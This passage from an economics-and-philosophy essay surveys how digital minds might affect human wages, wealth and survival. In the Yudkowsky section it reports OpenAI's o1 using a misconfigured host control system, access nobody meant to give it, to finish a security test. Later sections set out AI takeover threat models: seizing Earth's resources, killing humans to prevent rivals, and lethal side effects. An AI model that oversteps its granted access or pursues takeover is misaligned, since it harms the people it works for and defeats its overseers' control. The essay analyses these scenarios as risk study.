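He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. These are guesses rather than results calculated from the equation, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and reluctance to trust machines with important decisions. The estimates cover only wages, and he remains broadly optimistic about human welfare because people might live on investments, government support or charity.

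### Comparative advantage and the living wage

A common reply is that people would still find work because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than a trading partner would, even if the partner is faster at it. Suppose that in one hour a digital mind can write 100 reports or pack 20 boxes, and a person can write one report or pack two boxes. In the time it takes to pack one box, the digital mind could write five reports, but the person could write only half a report, so she has a comparative advantage in packing. If they trade at two reports per box, she can pack for an hour and receive four reports instead of writing one, and the digital mind gives up two reports per box instead of five.

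Barnett accepts this but points out that a gain from trade need not be enough to live on. Suppose that anyone can run another digital mind for 75 cents an hour, and that it can pack boxes for just under four cents each. Nobody will then pay a person more than that per box. Packing two boxes an hour would earn her 7.5 cents, or $150 for a 2,000-hour year, a fortieth of the $6,000 she needs. Yet a report now costs three-quarters of a cent, so an hour of packing buys ten of them, and she receives the whole gain from the trade.

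The theory implies only that a person who trades does at least as well as she would without trading. A farmer with his own land could refuse to trade and eat his own wheat, but someone with no land or savings would have nothing without trade, so the theory guarantees her very little.

### What might hold wages up

In the box-packing example, a digital mind still costs 75 cents an hour after it has learned to do everything. The economist Philip Trammell questions that kind of assumption in a reply to people who ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do their job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He argues that if a kilowatt-hour could produce that much, its owner could charge a lot for it, and the worker's pay need not fall. Robots lower pay across the whole economy only if adding more of them leaves each worker with less of something else, such as land.

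Trammell sorts the possibilities by how output changes when labour and capital both double, and by whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or people still add something extra when they work alongside machines that could do the work alone.

| If labour and capital both double | People still add something extra | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
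| Output doubles | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Barnett's argument belongs in the one cell where wages reliably fall. He commented under Trammell's post that they had found almost the same conditions, and he considers those conditions fairly plausible. Trammell thinks land holds wages down only weakly at present, because only a small share of output pays for natural resources. The thousandfold example partly supports him, since the expansion only halves the wage. But Trammell limits his claim to economies not too different from today's, and Barnett's long-run forecast is about a very different one.

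Wages can also fall without any shortage of land. Trammell describes an economy in which investors can put capital into tools for human workers or into production that uses machines alone. If the machine-only technology improves much faster, investors move their capital into it, and workers have fewer tools and earn less.

Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulate the path to full automation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). If machines take over every task within five years, output grows about ten times faster than it otherwise would, but wages collapse as automation nears completion. If some tasks remain for people, wages can recover once enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again. If the model includes a fixed input such as minerals, growth eventually stagnates as wages collapse. Trammell disputes their calculation of where wages would settle after full automation,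 saying it depends on an arbitrary choice about how to adjust the equation.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo offers a more hopeful model. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that computers can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. A person's wage then approaches the value of the computing it would take to replace her. Labour's share of output shrinks towards zero, but workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before such machines existed. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without the machines and produce what they used to.

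That argument holds only if labour and computing power are the sole scarce inputs. Restrepo says the logic "breaks down" if other finite resources matter, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the rest of the economy for them. A farming community that gave up computers would still need fields. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, note that Restrepo's results require machines to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also object that he compares full automation with no automation, when workers today would want to know whether they will be better off than they are now.

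Some work may stay with people because replacing them isn't worth the computing power. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, live performance and much else might never be automated, and Fortune (2026) summed up the idea by saying that most of what people do isn't important enough to replace. This would preserve jobs but not make them well paid, because employers would switch to machines if wages exceeded the cost of the computing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds that moving about and handling objects may take far more computing than mathematics. People could then keep doing essential physical jobs for a long time, and labour would keep a share of a growing economy.

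Customers may also value human service for its own sake. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* allows for services that carry status because a real person provides them. If spending on such services stays a constant share of world output, human wages rise with the economy. That share would depend on who has the money. Emulations might enjoy human company or pay to hear a human pianist, but a mind built from scratch with no interest in people would not. If such minds earned most of the income, human performers would depend mainly on other humans for customers.

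### Who would lose

Restrepo notes that even if land is scarce, combined wages and rents would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." But many people own no land, even though humanity as a whole may own it. Suppose Barnett's economy initially produces $100 of output, with $60 going to human workers, $30 to owners of capital and $10 to landowners. After the thousandfold expansion, the same workers receive $30 and the same landowners about $5,000.

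If the market argument is right, the same change that threatens people who live by wages could therefore enrich landowners enormously. At an annual rent of $150,000 a hectare, a tenant would pay the owner of the forty-hectare wheat field $6 million a year. Caplan, in *What the Future Holds*, agrees with Hanson that wages would fall to subsistence, but he expects humans to consume far more than subsistence because they would own more than their labour.

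## The view that humans could live well on property and a small share

People who lost every job to digital minds could still be rich if they owned part of the economy those minds built. A tiny share might be enough, because in a vastly larger economy it could be worth more than everything people have now. This view depends on most people owning something before the change, on very high growth, and on owners keeping their legal title afterwards.

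### Retiring all at once

In Hanson's scenario, all humans have to retire at about the same time. Until then they own all the land, buildings, company shares and patents, and the first ems cannot work without some of these. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that the em economy could double every month and human wealth would double with it.

Hanson's 1994 essay explains where the income would come from. When a copy repays the loan for its hardware, people who own shares in the lending firm receive part of each payment. If uploads compete hard for work and the law lets investors collect, much of what uploads earn goes to shareholders. He wrote that someone who had spread their savings widely could then stop working "yet get richer and richer."

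With growth that fast, a person could retire on very little. Suppose she has $1,000 in savings that double every month, and she spends $500 a month (the $6,000 a year from the earlier example). After she spends $500, the remaining $500 grows back to $1,000 by the next month. The table shows how much she would need at slower rates of growth, if her savings grow as fast as the economy and prices stay the same.

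| Time for the economy to double | Time to grow 10,000-fold | Savings that yield $500 a month indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (Hanson's em scenario) | 13 months | $1,000 |
| 18 months (Hanson's earlier growth model) | 20 years | $13,000 |
| 7.5 years (twice the present growth rate) | 100 years | $65,000 |
| 15 years (Hanson's figure for the industrial era) | 200 years | $130,000 |

Prices would probably change. In Barnett's equation, a thousandfold expansion raises land rents about 500-fold, so food might become very expensive for a retiree with shares but no land. Money would also still matter amid so much wealth. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that abundance would still be finite, so someone would have to allocate it, and that traders would still need prices.

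### What 0.01 percent would buy

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries, which are beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. The first policy gives everything to humans, the second gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and the third gives 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans.

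A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of well-being, would rate the split about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might rate it at least 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would be so much larger than today's. Each side gives up little and avoids the risk of ending up with nothing. Someone unsure which moral theory is right would have another reason to accept the split.

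Whether 0.01 percent is enough depends on the size of the economy. The world now produces about $120 trillion a year, or $15,000 a person, and 0.01 percent of that would give each person $1.50. If 8 billion people divided the money equally and prices did not rise, the same share would give them $1,500 each after the economy grew 1,000-fold and $6,000 each after it grew 4,000-fold. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold for 0.01 percent of it to equal today's output of $15,000 a person.

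A share of the Sun's output would be far more generous. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and 0.01 percent of that is about 200,000 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Divided among 8 billion people, that share would give each person nearly 5 terawatts, about a quarter of the power the whole world uses now.

If the two groups divided only the sunlight that reaches Earth, the human share would be about 17 terawatts. That is close to the roughly 20 terawatts of primary energy people use today, but sunlight has to be converted before it can power appliances. Solar panels that turned a fifth of it into electricity would supply about 3.5 terawatts, roughly what the world's power stations generate now. Clouds and air would reduce that amount.

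A 0.01 percent share of Earth's sunlight would not grow enough food. It is the sunlight that falls on about 51,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Costa Rica, and farms now cover nearly a thousand times as much. Each person would have about 6 square metres, but even someone living on bread needs a few hundred. Factories might make food from electricity instead, but 8 billion people eat about 0.8 terawatts' worth, so even factories that wasted no energy would need nearly a quarter of the 3.5 terawatts.

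Economic growth does not solve this problem, because the supply of land is fixed and rents grow along with everyone's income. If landowners receive a tenth of all income, as in the earlier example, humans with 0.01 percent of all income could rent at most 0.1 percent of the land by value, even if they bought nothing else. If all land cost the same, that would be about 19 square metres each. Remote farmland would cost less than average, but people could live on it only if it cost less than a tenth of the average.

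The compromise therefore works much better if the human share includes Earth's farmland, or the whole Earth. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so digital minds that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to humans. They would give up nearly everything, though, if they could not reach resources in space.

The claim that humans would find the split at least 90 percent as good as owning everything also depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them. Suppose each tenfold increase in wealth is worth as much to people as the one before. If the economy grew a hundred-million-fold, humans who owned all of it would gain eight tenfold increases. With 0.01 percent they would gain four, or half the benefit. An economy that used all the Sun's light would use about 20 trillion times as much energy as ours, and if output grew in proportion,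 the split would give humans about 70 percent of the benefit. The economy would have to grow tenfold 40 times for their share to give them 90 percent. Shulman and Bostrom's figure is more plausible for people who would be content once they had a good house and a long, healthy life.

### Paretotopia

Even if both sides could live well on their shares, one might still fight for more. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that very large gains weaken the motive to do so. A change is Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler calls a future in which everyone gains enormously "Paretotopia". His talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) describes a world in which billionaires build starships and the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

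Suppose two sides each own half of all resources. If the total grows by 50 percent and one side takes 90 percent of it, the other is left with less than a third of what it had before. If the total grows a thousandfold, the side left with 10 percent has 200 times what it started with.

Drexler assumes that each doubling of resources is worth about as much as the last. After the thousandfold expansion, an equal division gives each side about ten doublings, and taking everything gives the winner eleven. Even if the loser of a fight ended up with what it started with, a side would need more than a 91 percent chance of winning for the fight to be worth the risk. If resources grew by 50 percent instead, a 37 percent chance would be enough.

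The argument applies to humans, and probably to newly scanned ems, because they have human wants. A mind built from scratch to acquire as much matter and energy as possible would value the last star as much as the first, so the argument does not apply to it. In the thousandfold case, such a mind would fight if its chance of winning were slightly better than even. Ems might come to resemble it. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that selection among copies would favour those that value each extra unit of wealth about equally over the long term, almost up to the wealth of the whole world.

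Even a mind of that kind, if it already had 99.99 percent of everything, would gain very little by seizing the remaining 0.01 percent. The attempt would be a bad bet if it carried more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything. Digital minds much stronger than humans might face a smaller risk than that.

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (AI Prospects, 2024), Drexler concedes that some motives for conflict would survive. People who want higher status than their neighbours cannot all have it, however rich they become, and the desire for power over others "remains problematic". One side may also attack because it fears the other's weapons. Drexler thinks both sides could build defences strong enough to make unequal wealth safe, but does not show how in the article. Decision-makers would also have to expect the growth before it came, because if they expected a few percent a year, they would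 still see a reason to fight over what already exists.

### People with nothing to retire on

Humanity as a whole could become rich while many people starve. Savings of $1,000 might be enough in an economy that doubles every month, but people with no savings would have nothing to invest. Hanson says that people who own little besides their ability to work will run out of money and starve unless they arrange insurance or some form of sharing beforehand. Some past societies made such arrangements and others did not, and he expects future societies to vary too.

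Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent held no stocks in 2022. Many others have most of their savings in a house. A cheap house would gain little value from automation, because it isn't used to make robots, chips or electricity. Land might gain much more, but most of the price of a typical house is for the building or for being near other people. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

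Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs and so has a stake in the answer, argues in *Life after work* that even a small amount of capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement, because full automation would make the world so much richer. It also admits that people who own almost nothing might starve.

Hanson's preferred remedy is to act early. In 1994 he proposed letting people trade part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, so that a young worker with no savings would own something before her wages fell. In his interview with MIT IDE, he warned that the transition might take only five years once it began, and advised people to get assets or insurance without waiting for clear signs. He expected those who didn't to ask politicians for help afterwards. His fallback was to tax uploads and their copies and give the money to those who had lost out, though he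 noted that governments often fail to agree on policies that would leave everyone better off.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants in *Dos Capital* that a very small tax could keep everyone alive in great comfort if humans stayed in control of such an economy, though he doubts they would. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, a tax of 0.01 percent of output would raise as much as the whole world earns today.

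Most of that money would have to be reserved for humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds had an equal right to a basic income and kept copying themselves, equal payments would fall below what a human needs to live. Dividing the money according to who benefits most would be even worse for humans, because the amount that keeps one person alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

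A national tax would also leave out people in countries with little to tax. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones by importing machines for workers who had been poorly equipped. Once machines can run without those workers, Trammell and Patel expect the catching up to slow or stop, and a country's income to depend mainly on how much capital it already has. They favour a global tax on capital, at rates that rise with wealth. A Malawian farmer's retirement could then depend on whether other countries agreed to share the proceeds.

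### Shares that shrink

A person who retires with shares may own a shrinking part of the economy. Trammell and Patel argue that once nearly all income comes from capital, those who save the most and invest the best will eventually own almost everything. The rich may also have access to better investments. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and most small savers cannot invest in those companies.

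Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel's scenario assumes AIs own little. If the law lets AIs own capital, he expects them to invest better than humans and end up with all of it, even if nobody takes a human's property.

Owning a smaller share of the economy doesn't necessarily make people poorer. Suppose humans own half of an economy in which capital doubles every month, and they spend a tenth of their returns while digital minds reinvest all of theirs. After a year, the human share has fallen from 50 to 35 percent, but human wealth is more than 2,000 times larger. Mowshowitz says he would happily accept freedom from ageing and a thousand times his present wealth, even if other people owned galaxies.

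Humans living on their wealth would be in danger once the economy stopped growing. If they spent all their investment earnings plus 1 percent of their wealth each year, they would have half of it left after 69 years. Trusts that pay out only what their investments earn would prevent this, but the payments might not keep up with food prices if digital minds kept bidding for farmland. A family that owned a farm and never sold it would be safer.

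### Caplan's dispute with Hanson

Caplan accepts that humans would be rich in the world Hanson describes, but complains that Hanson's book says too little about them. In his Econlib review, he objects to Hanson's calling humans "marginalized" when they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". In a later Econlib post, he asks whether anyone should feel sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders because they do not assemble the cars themselves. Hanson is more cautious in his reply on Overcoming Bias, *Caplan on Age of Em*, where he says only that humans could own most of the em world "for a while".

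The two economists disagree sharply about growth. Hanson cites 3D printers that could make about half their own parts in three days, which suggests to him that factories could copy themselves within weeks or months. He also says that the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and has doubled about every 15 years under industry, and that another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

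Caplan replies that hundreds of bottlenecks stand in the way, including zoning rules, scarce natural resources and any important task that ems do badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson answers that similar obstacles must have existed before farming and industry, and that people eventually overcame them. Caplan responds that monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles.

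If Caplan is right about growth, the 0.01 percent share is far too small for at least a century. At twice today's growth rate, 0.01 percent of the economy would take about 100 years to equal today's output. Retirees would need about $65,000 in savings, instead of $1,000, to live on $500 a month. But slower growth would give people more time to save and governments more time to set up a tax.

They also disagree about whether humans would keep what they own. Hanson compares humans in the em era to today's retirees. Workers do not kill retirees and take their savings, partly because they are fond of some retirees and partly because an attack would threaten laws and banks that everyone relies on. Ems that used the same laws and banks as humans might leave humans and their property alone for the same reasons.

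Caplan objects that fast ems would have many more chances to change their minds. He calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the risk would be about 40 percent in a single human year. This implies about 100 generations a year, each lasting ten subjective years for ems running at 1,000 times human speed. If generations lasted 25 subjective years, there would be 40 a year and the risk would be 18 percent. If the risk per generation were 1 in 10,000, the total risk over 100 generations would be only 1 percent.

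The calculation also treats the risk in each generation as independent. If the main uncertainty is whether em institutions protect property at all, good institutions could keep the risk low for every generation. Caplan expects the opposite, and argues in a short summary for Econlib that ems would lose their ties to humans within a few em generations, while the humans held most of the wealth and contributed nothing.

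Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era. He did not dispute the arithmetic. Caplan answered that guarantees were irrelevant, because his argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out within a year.

Caplan still hopes the age of em comes, though he thinks it astronomically unlikely. He expects people to copy only the most docile and hard-working minds, which would leave humans in charge of politics and business. His warning applies to ems that can feel resentment as ordinary humans do.

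## The view that stronger digital minds would simply take what humans have

Being stronger than humans and indifferent to them would be enough for digital minds to take what humans own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that such minds would take even resources that added almost nothing to their wealth. He writes about superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, and his argument applies most directly to minds built from scratch.

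### The price of Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky was answering people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he assumes that they could surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth alive, they would have to leave a gap. The share of sunlight that passes through the gap is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

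πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

Here R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, both in metres. The builders would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of their income. Yudkowsky compares them to the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77, and Arnault would not give someone $77 just because they asked.

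A mind would leave the gap only if v > c, where v is the value it places on whatever lives on Earth and c is the value of what it gives up by leaving the gap. The size of the solar system makes c very small compared with the mind's total resources, but does not affect v. If v is zero, the mind would not make even a tiny sacrifice. Random generosity would not help either. If Arnault gave $77 at a time to causes chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that.

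Yudkowsky says his argument refutes only the claim that a large solar system would protect humans from minds that don't care about them. If the minds did care, humans would not need a large solar system to be safe, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Humans might offer to buy the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault one Oreo for $77. Arnault might get $77 worth of enjoyment from it, but he won't pay that much if a shop sells the same cookie for less. Comparative advantage does not show that trading is always more profitable than taking.

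Humans would have to pay a very high price for sunlight. If panels turned a fifth of Earth's sunlight into electricity, they could run about 50 trillion H100-class chips. On Carlsmith's central estimate of one chip per mind, that is about 6,000 digital minds for every person now alive. To pay for the light, each person would have to produce something worth more to the buyers than what those 6,000 minds could make.

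### Why some mind would want all of it

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument needs at least one mind that keeps wanting more energy. He thinks AI companies would produce one. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies make money from systems that keep working on hard problems, so they will keep building them.

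His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to get a secret text by breaking into a program on another computer, but the program failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system on the machine that hosted the test, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. It used access that nobody had meant to give it, which supports part of his argument. But its task was over once it had the text, and a mind that wanted all the Sun's light would need a goal with no such end point.

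He suggests two ways such a goal might arise. A mind that wanted only a modest result might find it easiest to build a servant that pursued the result without limit. Training might also leave a mind with a hundred unrelated goals, and only one of them would need to be a goal that a little more energy would always help it achieve.

### Moravec's marsupials

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar conclusion from competition between species. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes his account of South America ten million years ago, when sea separated it from North America and it had marsupial equivalents of deer and big cats. After a land bridge formed, Moravec says, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He expected superior robots to do the same to humans in a completely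 free market.

In his book *Robot*, Moravec (1999) describes how humans could lose access to resources without anyone stealing them, as in the market argument. Robotic industries competing with one another "incidentally" push the price of matter, energy and space beyond what humans can pay. He thinks taxes on the robots could support people "in high style", perhaps for a long time. He also calls intelligent machines the children of our minds and expects them to share our goals and values.

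The marsupials did better than his account suggests. According to Animal Diversity Web, about 70 marsupial species live in Central and South America today. Some northern arrivals also avoided competing with the natives. Fossils suggest that relatives of the raccoon reached South America several million years before most other northern mammals and became large omnivores, a role that no native species filled. Two groups can share a continent if they live on different resources, but digital minds would need sunlight and flat land, which wheat farmers also use.

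### Seizure and side effects

Stronger minds could destroy humans on purpose or as a by-product. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives two reasons why an indifferent AI might do it on purpose: it could burn living things for energy, and people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first.

A digital mind that can reach the Sun would have little reason to take the energy stored in living things. All the living matter on Earth holds roughly 2 × 10^22 joules, which the Sun gives off in about 50 millionths of a second. That energy would be worth more to an AI still confined to Earth, because it equals more than a day of all the sunlight that falls on the planet.

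Fear of rivals is a better reason, especially for an AI that is only slightly stronger than humans. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them all for ever. In the discussion below Soares's essay, the philosopher Carl Shulman replies that even several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with keeping that person alive. A very powerful civilisation could easily supply those guards, but an AI at war might not have them to spare.

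The second route needs no decision about humans at all. If AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking, "we tend to die as a side effect." Collectors might shade Earth long before they enclosed the Sun. Leaving aside changes in clouds and ice, a planet's temperature varies with the fourth root of the sunlight it absorbs:

T ∝ S^(1/4)

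Earth radiates heat into space at an effective temperature of about 255 kelvin, so losing a tenth of its sunlight would cool it by nearly 7 degrees. Spreading ice would then reflect more light and cool it further. For comparison, the last ice age at its coldest was about 6 degrees colder than the centuries before industrialization.

Factories could also change the air. Chip-makers use carbon tetrafluoride to etch silicon, and over a century a tonne of it warms the planet about 7,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Destroying the gas before it escapes costs money, and owners who needed neither harvests nor breathable air would have less reason to pay. Waste heat is another danger. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mentions boiling oceans as one way industrial expansion might kill people.

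The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who also replied to Soares, thinks damage to the climate from rapid industrial growth is more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. The damage could happen much earlier, with factories on Earth. The owner of the forty-hectare wheat field might keep his title deed but lose every harvest to cold or drought, and property law alone would not protect him because nobody would have taken his field.

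### How much concern would be enough

Christiano accepts that an AI would lose some resources by sparing humans, but thinks the loss is so small that almost any concern for them would outweigh it. He guesses that an AI could gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion more resources by killing everyone. Keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion into space by roughly a month. Distant galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands, so a delay would leave the AI with less to use, but the reachable universe shrinks by only about one part in five billion each year, or one part in 60 billion each month.

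One trillionth of the world's output today is about $120 a year. Humanity spends far more than that on protecting wildlife, and on honouring gods whose existence many of the funders doubt. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, with room for a little concern about the civilisation that made it. Yudkowsky's point about a hundred goals also supports this view, because if one of them can require endless energy, another can favour keeping humans alive.

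Soares replies that making an AI care slightly about humans is nearly as hard as making it care a great deal, if the concern has to survive as the AI becomes more capable and reflects on its values. The AI might also care about something merely close to humans. People who wanted to preserve nature might still remove the suffering of wild animals, and end up with animals very unlike today's. An AI might likewise prefer an improved imitation of humanity to the people who already exist.

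A small amount of concern for a species can leave most of its population unprotected. Soares points out that people still keep horses out of affection, but the horse population fell dramatically after the car arrived. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. A species can survive such a fall even though most of the individuals that would otherwise have lived never do. An AI that wanted some humans to exist might likewise be content with a few thousand.

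Christiano also suggests that an AI might spare humans as a kind of bargain. A civilisation elsewhere that had kept control of its own AIs could simulate AIs that believed they had just defeated their makers, and reward those that behaved kindly. An AI that had really defeated its makers could not be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation, so it might spare humans because doing so would take little and could earn a reward. Soares doesn't rule out unusual rescues, such as an AI storing human brain states and selling them to aliens. But he says that people who ask why an AI would kill them are usually hoping that it will leave them alone, not that it will store their brain states.

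Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people closer to 50 percent than to 99. Another commenter first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover by AIs with the wrong goals would kill more than 99 percent of humanity, and later lowered it to about 20 percent. These numbers are guesses about minds that nobody has built. Christiano's arithmetic on the resources needed to spare humans is persuasive, but we can't tell from it whether an AI would value humans at all.

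### Many minds with different aims

Digital minds might also fail to act together. Suppose 100 of them own equal shares of the Sun's output and only one cares about humans. That one could buy Earth's sunlight from the others for about 4.5 cents of every million dollars it earned. Even if friendliness were rare, it might be quite likely that at least one of the 100 owners would be friendly.

Its purchase would protect Earth only if the other 99 minds respected it. If nobody enforced the agreement, a single mind that wanted the light and could defeat the buyer could undo it. Yudkowsky argues similarly that if one AI company stopped after building an easygoing system, others would carry on, so he does not expect every member of a varied group of superintelligences to be content with a little sunlight.

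Rivalry between AIs could be more dangerous to humans than AIs' indifference to them. In the long run, a society of AIs loses almost nothing by delaying its growth a few days, but an AI at war with another might lose everything through such a delay. It might therefore strip a farming region for metal or run its factories without pollution controls, even if it would have preferred to spare the people living there. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead so quickly that long fights over resources would not happen. If he is right, humans would face less risk from war but could not rely on a friendly rival to protect them.

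### Whether emulations would stay loyal

Yudkowsky and Soares welcome the idea of one day building minds that surpass humanity, provided that nobody kills people to make way for them. They say this in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A newly scanned em would still care about humans. An emulated schoolteacher, for example, might have a living sister, former pupils and a town she remembers fondly. If she earned $50,000 a year and would give $1 of it to keep Earth alive, she would be offering a share of her income about 44,000 times as large as the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. The sunlight argument therefore does not apply to her unless something changes what she cares about.

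Her concern might still not prevent incidental harm. People have wiped out species that most of them would have paid a little to save, because each hunter or polluter gained from carrying on while everyone shared the loss. Not all humans care about strangers, either. Joy reports that Moravec himself warned how dangerous a human could be after becoming an "unbounded superintelligent robot".

The gap between ordinary people and enhanced humans, whom Korinek and Stiglitz would treat as a separate species, might also grow. Human intelligence varies little compared with the gap between humans and the next most intelligent species. If people could buy more intelligence, the rich would have to keep buying it to avoid falling behind one another, while everyone else waited for older enhancements to become free. The faster the technology improved, the further behind the free version would be. Korinek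 and Stiglitz compare this with health care, noting that life expectancy in the richest countries is two-thirds longer than in the least developed ones.

In Korinek and Stiglitz's economic model, enhanced humans end up in the same position relative to ordinary humans as machines that developed on their own, but this doesn't mean the enhanced would stop caring about ordinary humans. The health comparison partly suggests the opposite, since rich countries give roughly 0.3 percent of their national income in aid, which is millions of times the share of the Sun's output that the enhanced would give up by sparing Earth's sunlight. Korinek and Stiglitz also compare humans trying to control superintelligent machines to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. However, two-year-olds can inherit houses and keep them because adults enforce the law on their behalf.

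Selection among copies could change ems more thoroughly. Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worries that ems who only work and multiply would outcompete those who spend time on art, play and friendship. Some might replace parts of their minds with more efficient modules until nothing conscious remained. Loyalty to humans could disappear in the same way, because it also costs money.

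How fast this would happen depends on what loyalty costs. Suppose two lines of ems start out equally numerous, and the loyal line spends a fraction s of its resources on humans and has that much less for making copies. After n generations, the ratio of loyal to disloyal ems is

(1 − s)^n

If loyalty puts ems at a 1 percent disadvantage per generation, the ratio of loyal to disloyal ems falls to 1 in 1,000 after about 690 generations. At the 100 generations a year that Caplan's calculation implies, this would take about seven years. If the disadvantage is only 4.5 parts in 10 billion, the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, the same fall would take about 15 billion generations, or 150 million years. Selection could therefore quickly remove ems who gave humans a generous income, but it would have almost no direct effect on ems who merely left Earth its sunlight.

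Even if loyalty to humans put ems at no disadvantage, it could still fade, because nothing would select for keeping it. Ems who had lived for thousands of subjective years might forget why humans had mattered to their ancestors. Whether this happened would depend largely on how people made new copies. If each of Hanson's eight-hour workers started from the same archived schoolteacher, it would remember her sister as clearly as she did. Long-lived ems who copied themselves late in life would pass on any changes in their memories and loyalties.

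Ems could also be dangerous while still loyal to some humans. Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that the risk depends heavily on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processors, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if attackers can easily steal computing power, since whoever stole the most could run the most minds. An emulated soldier might take over another country's data centres out of loyalty to her own. Eckersley and Sandberg think it would probably be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, while computers are slower, because its effects would then be more gradual.

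## The view that digital minds would have the stronger moral claim

Digital minds could also gain resources through moral argument. If a hectare of land or a kilowatt of power did far more good for them than for humans, fair-minded people might feel obliged to give it up. The farmer in the earlier example could lose his forty hectares at a public hearing, without being threatened or outbid, if the council found that the land could support more digital lives than human ones.

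Digital minds would not have to be greedy or indifferent to humans for this view to hold. An emulated schoolteacher who loved her human sister might reluctantly side with the council. Unlike the arguments about prices and force, though, the view depends on digital minds having well-being that matters morally.

### How a digital mind could benefit more than a human

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He meant them as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Shulman and Bostrom think digital technology could make such beings real. They call them "super-beneficiaries", meaning beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into their own well-being. A "super-patient", by contrast, has higher moral status than a human,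 so its toothache would matter more than an equally painful human one.

Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to superhuman well-being, the simplest of which is needing fewer resources to live. In their example described earlier, the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. If a month of life is worth as much to a digital mind as to a human, the digital minds get 120 times as much good from the same energy.

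A faster digital mind gets little extra well-being per unit of energy, because the energy needed to run it rises roughly in proportion to its speed. But speed does increase how much one individual can usefully spend. A person with ten houses gains little from an eleventh, while a digital mind could spend the same money on another century of experience.

Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans can. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having offspring, but no single meal matters as much, because starving takes weeks. Natural selection would therefore have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer could build a mind whose best pleasures were as intense as our worst pains, and leave out the boredom that makes human pleasures fade.

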